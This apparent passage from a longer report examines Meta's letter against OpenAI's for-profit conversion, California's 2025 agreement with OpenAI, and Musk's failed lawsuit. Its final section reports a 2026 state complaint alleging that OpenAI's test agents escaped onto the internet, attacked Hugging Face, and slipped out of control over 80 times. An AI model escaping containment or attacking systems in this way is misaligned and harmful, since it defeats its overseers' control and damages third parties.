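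Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that both men had an interest in holding OpenAI back, but he took the underlying dispute seriously. He said companies should be free to change their legal form, but nonprofit status can give a startup an advantage, especially in attracting investors, and the outcome would probably affect how other companies set themselves up. His point about investors doesn't apply well to OpenAI, since its investors wanted nonprofit control to end.

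Some people who disliked Meta agreed with its letter, including a forum user who shared it and wrote that Meta "sucks" but was "very right" in this case. A later *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who worry about AI risk, included Meta's letter alongside appeals from Public Citizen, California nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. The list's compiler welcomed the variety of opponents but thought the Not For Private Gain open letter had the most rigorous legal arguments. The compiler also asked whether the conversion would be good or bad for AI safety, given that many people wanted American companies to win the race to build advanced AI.

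Some of Meta's allies on that list had different goals from Meta's. Not For Private Gain called for the nonprofit to keep control of a working laboratory, but the pause Meta requested would have left the laboratory with no income.

Amelia Martella, who directs Fordham University's Corporate Law Center, told Fortune in August 2025 that Musk had "a mixed motive for sure". She thought he was probably trying to control all the successful AI companies, but she didn't necessarily disagree with him that turning OpenAI into a for-profit was bad for humanity. Meta's motives seem to have been similarly mixed.

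### Whether Meta's self-interest weakens its argument

Anyone can check the legal core of Meta's argument against the wording of OpenAI's certificate without trusting Meta, and Bonta's office had quoted similar language before Meta did. Gonzalez Rogers also kept the law and the motive apart when she ruled on Musk's motion in March 2025. She mentioned evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She still judged the charitable trust question on its merits and called it "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She denied the injunction but thought the public interest important enough to offer an early trial.

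Competitors can be useful to a regulator because they understand the market, can afford lawyers, and have a reason to read the filings closely, which most people do not. Bonta lost nothing by reading Meta's letter, and his power to act did not depend on who had complained.

Meta's self-interest matters more in judging what Bonta should have done. A competitor gains from a pause in OpenAI's business even if the pause ruins the charity, which is a good reason to distrust Meta's request.

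Self-interest matters most in judging Meta's endorsement of Musk and Zilis. Anyone who sues on the public's behalf has to want what is good for the public, but Musk owned a company that would profit if OpenAI failed. Meta would profit too, so its claim that he was "well-positioned to represent the interests of Californians" deserves very little weight.

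## What California and the courts did about each request

Bonta carried out the review Meta wanted, but he had started it before Meta sent its letter. He negotiated the deal's terms instead of suing to stop it, and he refused to let Musk and Zilis represent the public. No regulator or court paused OpenAI's business, and none has published a finding on whether the nonprofit received too little for the assets it transferred in earlier years.

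### An investigation that began before the letter

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said on 28 October 2025 that his office had been investigating OpenAI's plans "over the last year and a half". That would mean the investigation began in about April 2024, eight months before Meta's letter. He may have been rounding up, since his office's earliest known letter to OpenAI about the conversion is Lamerdin's of 6 December 2024, but that was still six days before Meta's.

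Delaware Attorney General Jennings had also opened a review early, on 9 October 2024, in response to news of the conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of a charity, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to analyze the deal.

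Many others also made appeals. Public Citizen first asked Bonta to look into OpenAI's nonprofit status on 9 January 2024. In the last days of December 2024, Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, filed a brief supporting Musk's motion for an injunction, and Jennings filed one to tell the judge about her review. On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month, former OpenAI employees and legal scholars sent both attorneys general the Not For Private Gain letter. In May, OpenAI sent Bonta a reply to the petition.

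### OpenAI's change of plan

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. Only weeks earlier, it had argued that investors would not fund it on those terms. OpenAI needed to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Tong in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That deadline probably helped the attorneys general a great deal, because a lawsuit by either state could easily have outlasted the funding offer.

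The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, calls itself one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's decision. Neither account mentions Meta. Meta's letter may have added a little pressure, but there is no public evidence that it changed what either attorney general did.

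### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, and OpenAI made these commitments, among others:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them. It has these powers through a special class of shares, called Class N.
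- On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The corporation gives the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge.
- The nonprofit and the corporation both keep their headquarters in California.

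The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and attends the corporation's board meetings only as an observer. Bonta's office also gets regular meetings with both organizations.

The nonprofit's shares were worth about $130 billion, or roughly 26 percent of a company valued at $500 billion. Under the earlier conversion plan, it would reportedly have received about 24 percent. Its stake was therefore similar under both plans, and the dollar value rose mostly because investors valued OpenAI more highly. The new plan's main benefit to the nonprofit was that it kept control.

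Some of the commitments have exceptions. OpenAI can move its headquarters if the boards decide that their legal duties require it, and the nonprofit can give up its Class N shares if it chooses. The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to a move, a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a reduction in its power over directors. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop such a change.

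Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the recapitalization. Meta had urged him to take direct action, and he negotiated with OpenAI, knowing he could sue if the talks failed. As a result, the nonprofit kept control. But OpenAI could now sell ordinary shares to investors, so Meta did not get the weaker competitor that blocking the deal might have produced.

### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

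Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, mainly because directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety and security. The coalition still considered the restructuring inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Directors may weigh shareholders' interests on prices, products and most other business decisions, as they would at any public benefit corporation.

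Other critics think the nonprofit's control is close to nominal because nearly the same people run both organizations. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published on the deal's first anniversary, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the corporation's board. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom OpenAI appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for adding such a director. The other nine would be voting on their own seats if the nonprofit's board considered replacing the corporation's directors.

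Parent companies often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board, usually to keep control. This is riskier at OpenAI because the parent is a charity and the subsidiary has outside shareholders who want a return. Bonta's office anticipated the problem, but its remedy for directors who serve on both boards was annual training in their legal duties, which seems weak.

The critics also point to directors' outside investments. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Their holdings don't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal, but independent directors would be better placed to check.

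The nonprofit has substantial legal powers, and its board used similar ones to fire Altman in 2023. The present board seems unlikely to use them against the company's management, both because its membership overlaps with that of the company's board and because the 2023 attempt failed.

### Past transfers and the pause

Meta had asked Bonta to examine whether OpenAI had already drained the nonprofit of staff and technology. He may have done so privately, but he published no findings. The memorandum deals with the 2025 transaction and, under one clause, does not settle anyone's rights over any other transaction. Bonta also reserved all his own rights. California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over misused charitable assets, so he may still have time to challenge OpenAI's 2019 transfer to the capped-profit company.

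Bonta relied on OpenAI's information about the fairness of the 2025 deal, including its representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. In May 2026, during Musk's trial, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The coalition argued that the trial had revealed poor accounting for those assets, and one of its members said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta.

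Bonta promised not to object to the deal on the condition that OpenAI had left out nothing material. Opponents of the deal allege that it did. If they are right, the consequences could be serious, but there is no public sign that Bonta has reopened the matter.

Meta asked for a pause in OpenAI's for-profit activities, but neither attorney general nor any court ordered one. The safety committee can halt a release, but this power only slightly resembles a pause, since it is meant for dangerous models and leaves the rest of the business running. Musk's request for a narrower freeze also failed.

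### The ruling on Musk's motion

On 4 March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused all four orders Musk and his fellow plaintiffs wanted. xAI relied on three news articles to support the claim that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its competitors, and could not produce a statement from any investor. Altman denied the claim under oath. The plaintiffs also objected to two people's links to both Microsoft and OpenAI, but both had given up their roles at OpenAI before the plaintiffs raised the issue, so there was nothing for an order to stop.

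The request to freeze the conversion came closer to succeeding. Musk said his donations had created a charitable trust, but no contract or gift document set any terms for them. He relied mainly on emails, including one from September 2017 in which he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

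Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had sought Musk's money on those terms. But she said it was a toss-up whether he would win, partly because he had considered a for-profit himself. That was not enough for a preliminary injunction, which requires a stronger case than most claims need to reach trial.

Assuming there was a trust, the judge's other findings favored Musk. She thought an order against a breach would serve the public and would not be unfair to OpenAI, as long as the case moved quickly. She also accepted that serious and irreparable harm occurs "when the public's money is used to fund a non-profit's conversion". At the hearing, Musk's lawyers had described that harm as an unfair advantage over competitors that had no tax-subsidized money. Meta had made the same complaint to Bonta, so this was the closest any judge came to endorsing its argument.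 She did not decide whether OpenAI had done this or say whether other startups would try it.

The judge offered to hold a trial on the conversion in the fall of 2025 if the other claims were postponed. She expected the whole case to take until 2027 or 2028. The trial took place in the spring of 2026, months after OpenAI completed the recapitalization.

### Why California turned down Musk and Zilis

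In the same ruling, Gonzalez Rogers accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Musk could sue over the alleged trust as the donor who had created it, so he did not need Bonta's permission for his main claim. This made Meta's endorsement less useful than it might have seemed. Musk and Zilis did need Bonta's permission to sue over self-dealing, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim because he had not given it.

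Applicants must persuade the attorney general that their lawsuit would serve the public before they can become relators. Even if they succeed, the self-dealing law requires them to include him in the case, so the state keeps a say in a lawsuit that someone else is paying for.

Bonta's office refused on 14 April 2025. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She added that, as a general rule, "a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought". Musk's group had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets two months earlier. OpenAI told the court about the refusal the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

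Musk's lawyer replied that the state had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was, Tong reported. The bid's terms partly support that, since Musk had offered to withdraw it if OpenAI halted the conversion. But he was still trying to buy a charity's assets, and he owned a competitor. In June Noble declined to reconsider, writing that there was "no statutory basis" for doing so, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

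OpenAI had meanwhile published emails from 2017, when its founders were discussing a for-profit company. OpenAI said Musk supported the idea and wanted majority ownership and control. Together with his later email demanding a commitment to the nonprofit, the emails suggest that he cared at least as much about who ran a for-profit OpenAI as about whether one should exist. In refusing, Noble directly answered Meta's claim that Musk was a suitable representative for Californians. Noble's objection rested on what Musk stood to gain in 2025, so it would hold even if Musk's motives in 2017 had been entirely charitable.

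### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury, whose findings do not bind the judge, decided that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors were unanimous, according to The American Bazaar. They found that any harm to him had happened before the legal cutoff date for his claims. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) has answers only to the questions about time limits, so the jury did not decide the allegations themselves. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and said substantial evidence supported it.

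Musk had sought damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A win could have come close to giving Meta what it wanted. Musk dismissed the loss as "a calendar technicality". He was right that the court had not cleared OpenAI of breaking a charitable trust. But time limits matter in a case like this, where investors and employees have relied for years on the structure the lawsuit would undo.

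Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No ruling is publicly known, and appeals there commonly take a year or more. Even if he persuades the judges that he sued in time, they would probably send the case back to the trial court to decide whether a trust existed. The time limits on his claims do not determine what Bonta can do, because the state sues in its own right.

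### Bonta's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety

Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over cybersecurity. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

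Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires him to prove that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement. The complaint's opening pages set out the case without mentioning the agreement, so the lawsuit does not appear to depend on it. The two do overlap, because OpenAI had promised in 2025 to keep Bonta's office informed about its operations. His office served a subpoena in the fall of 2026, as it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he now accuses the company of answering with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

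He could have brought a claim under the memorandum in the same San Francisco court, but the memorandum sets no penalties for breaking its terms. The laws he chose let him seek fines and court-ordered changes. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July.

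Bonta named the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant alongside the corporation it controls. If he wins, some of the money could come from the foundation, whose assets Meta had urged him to protect.
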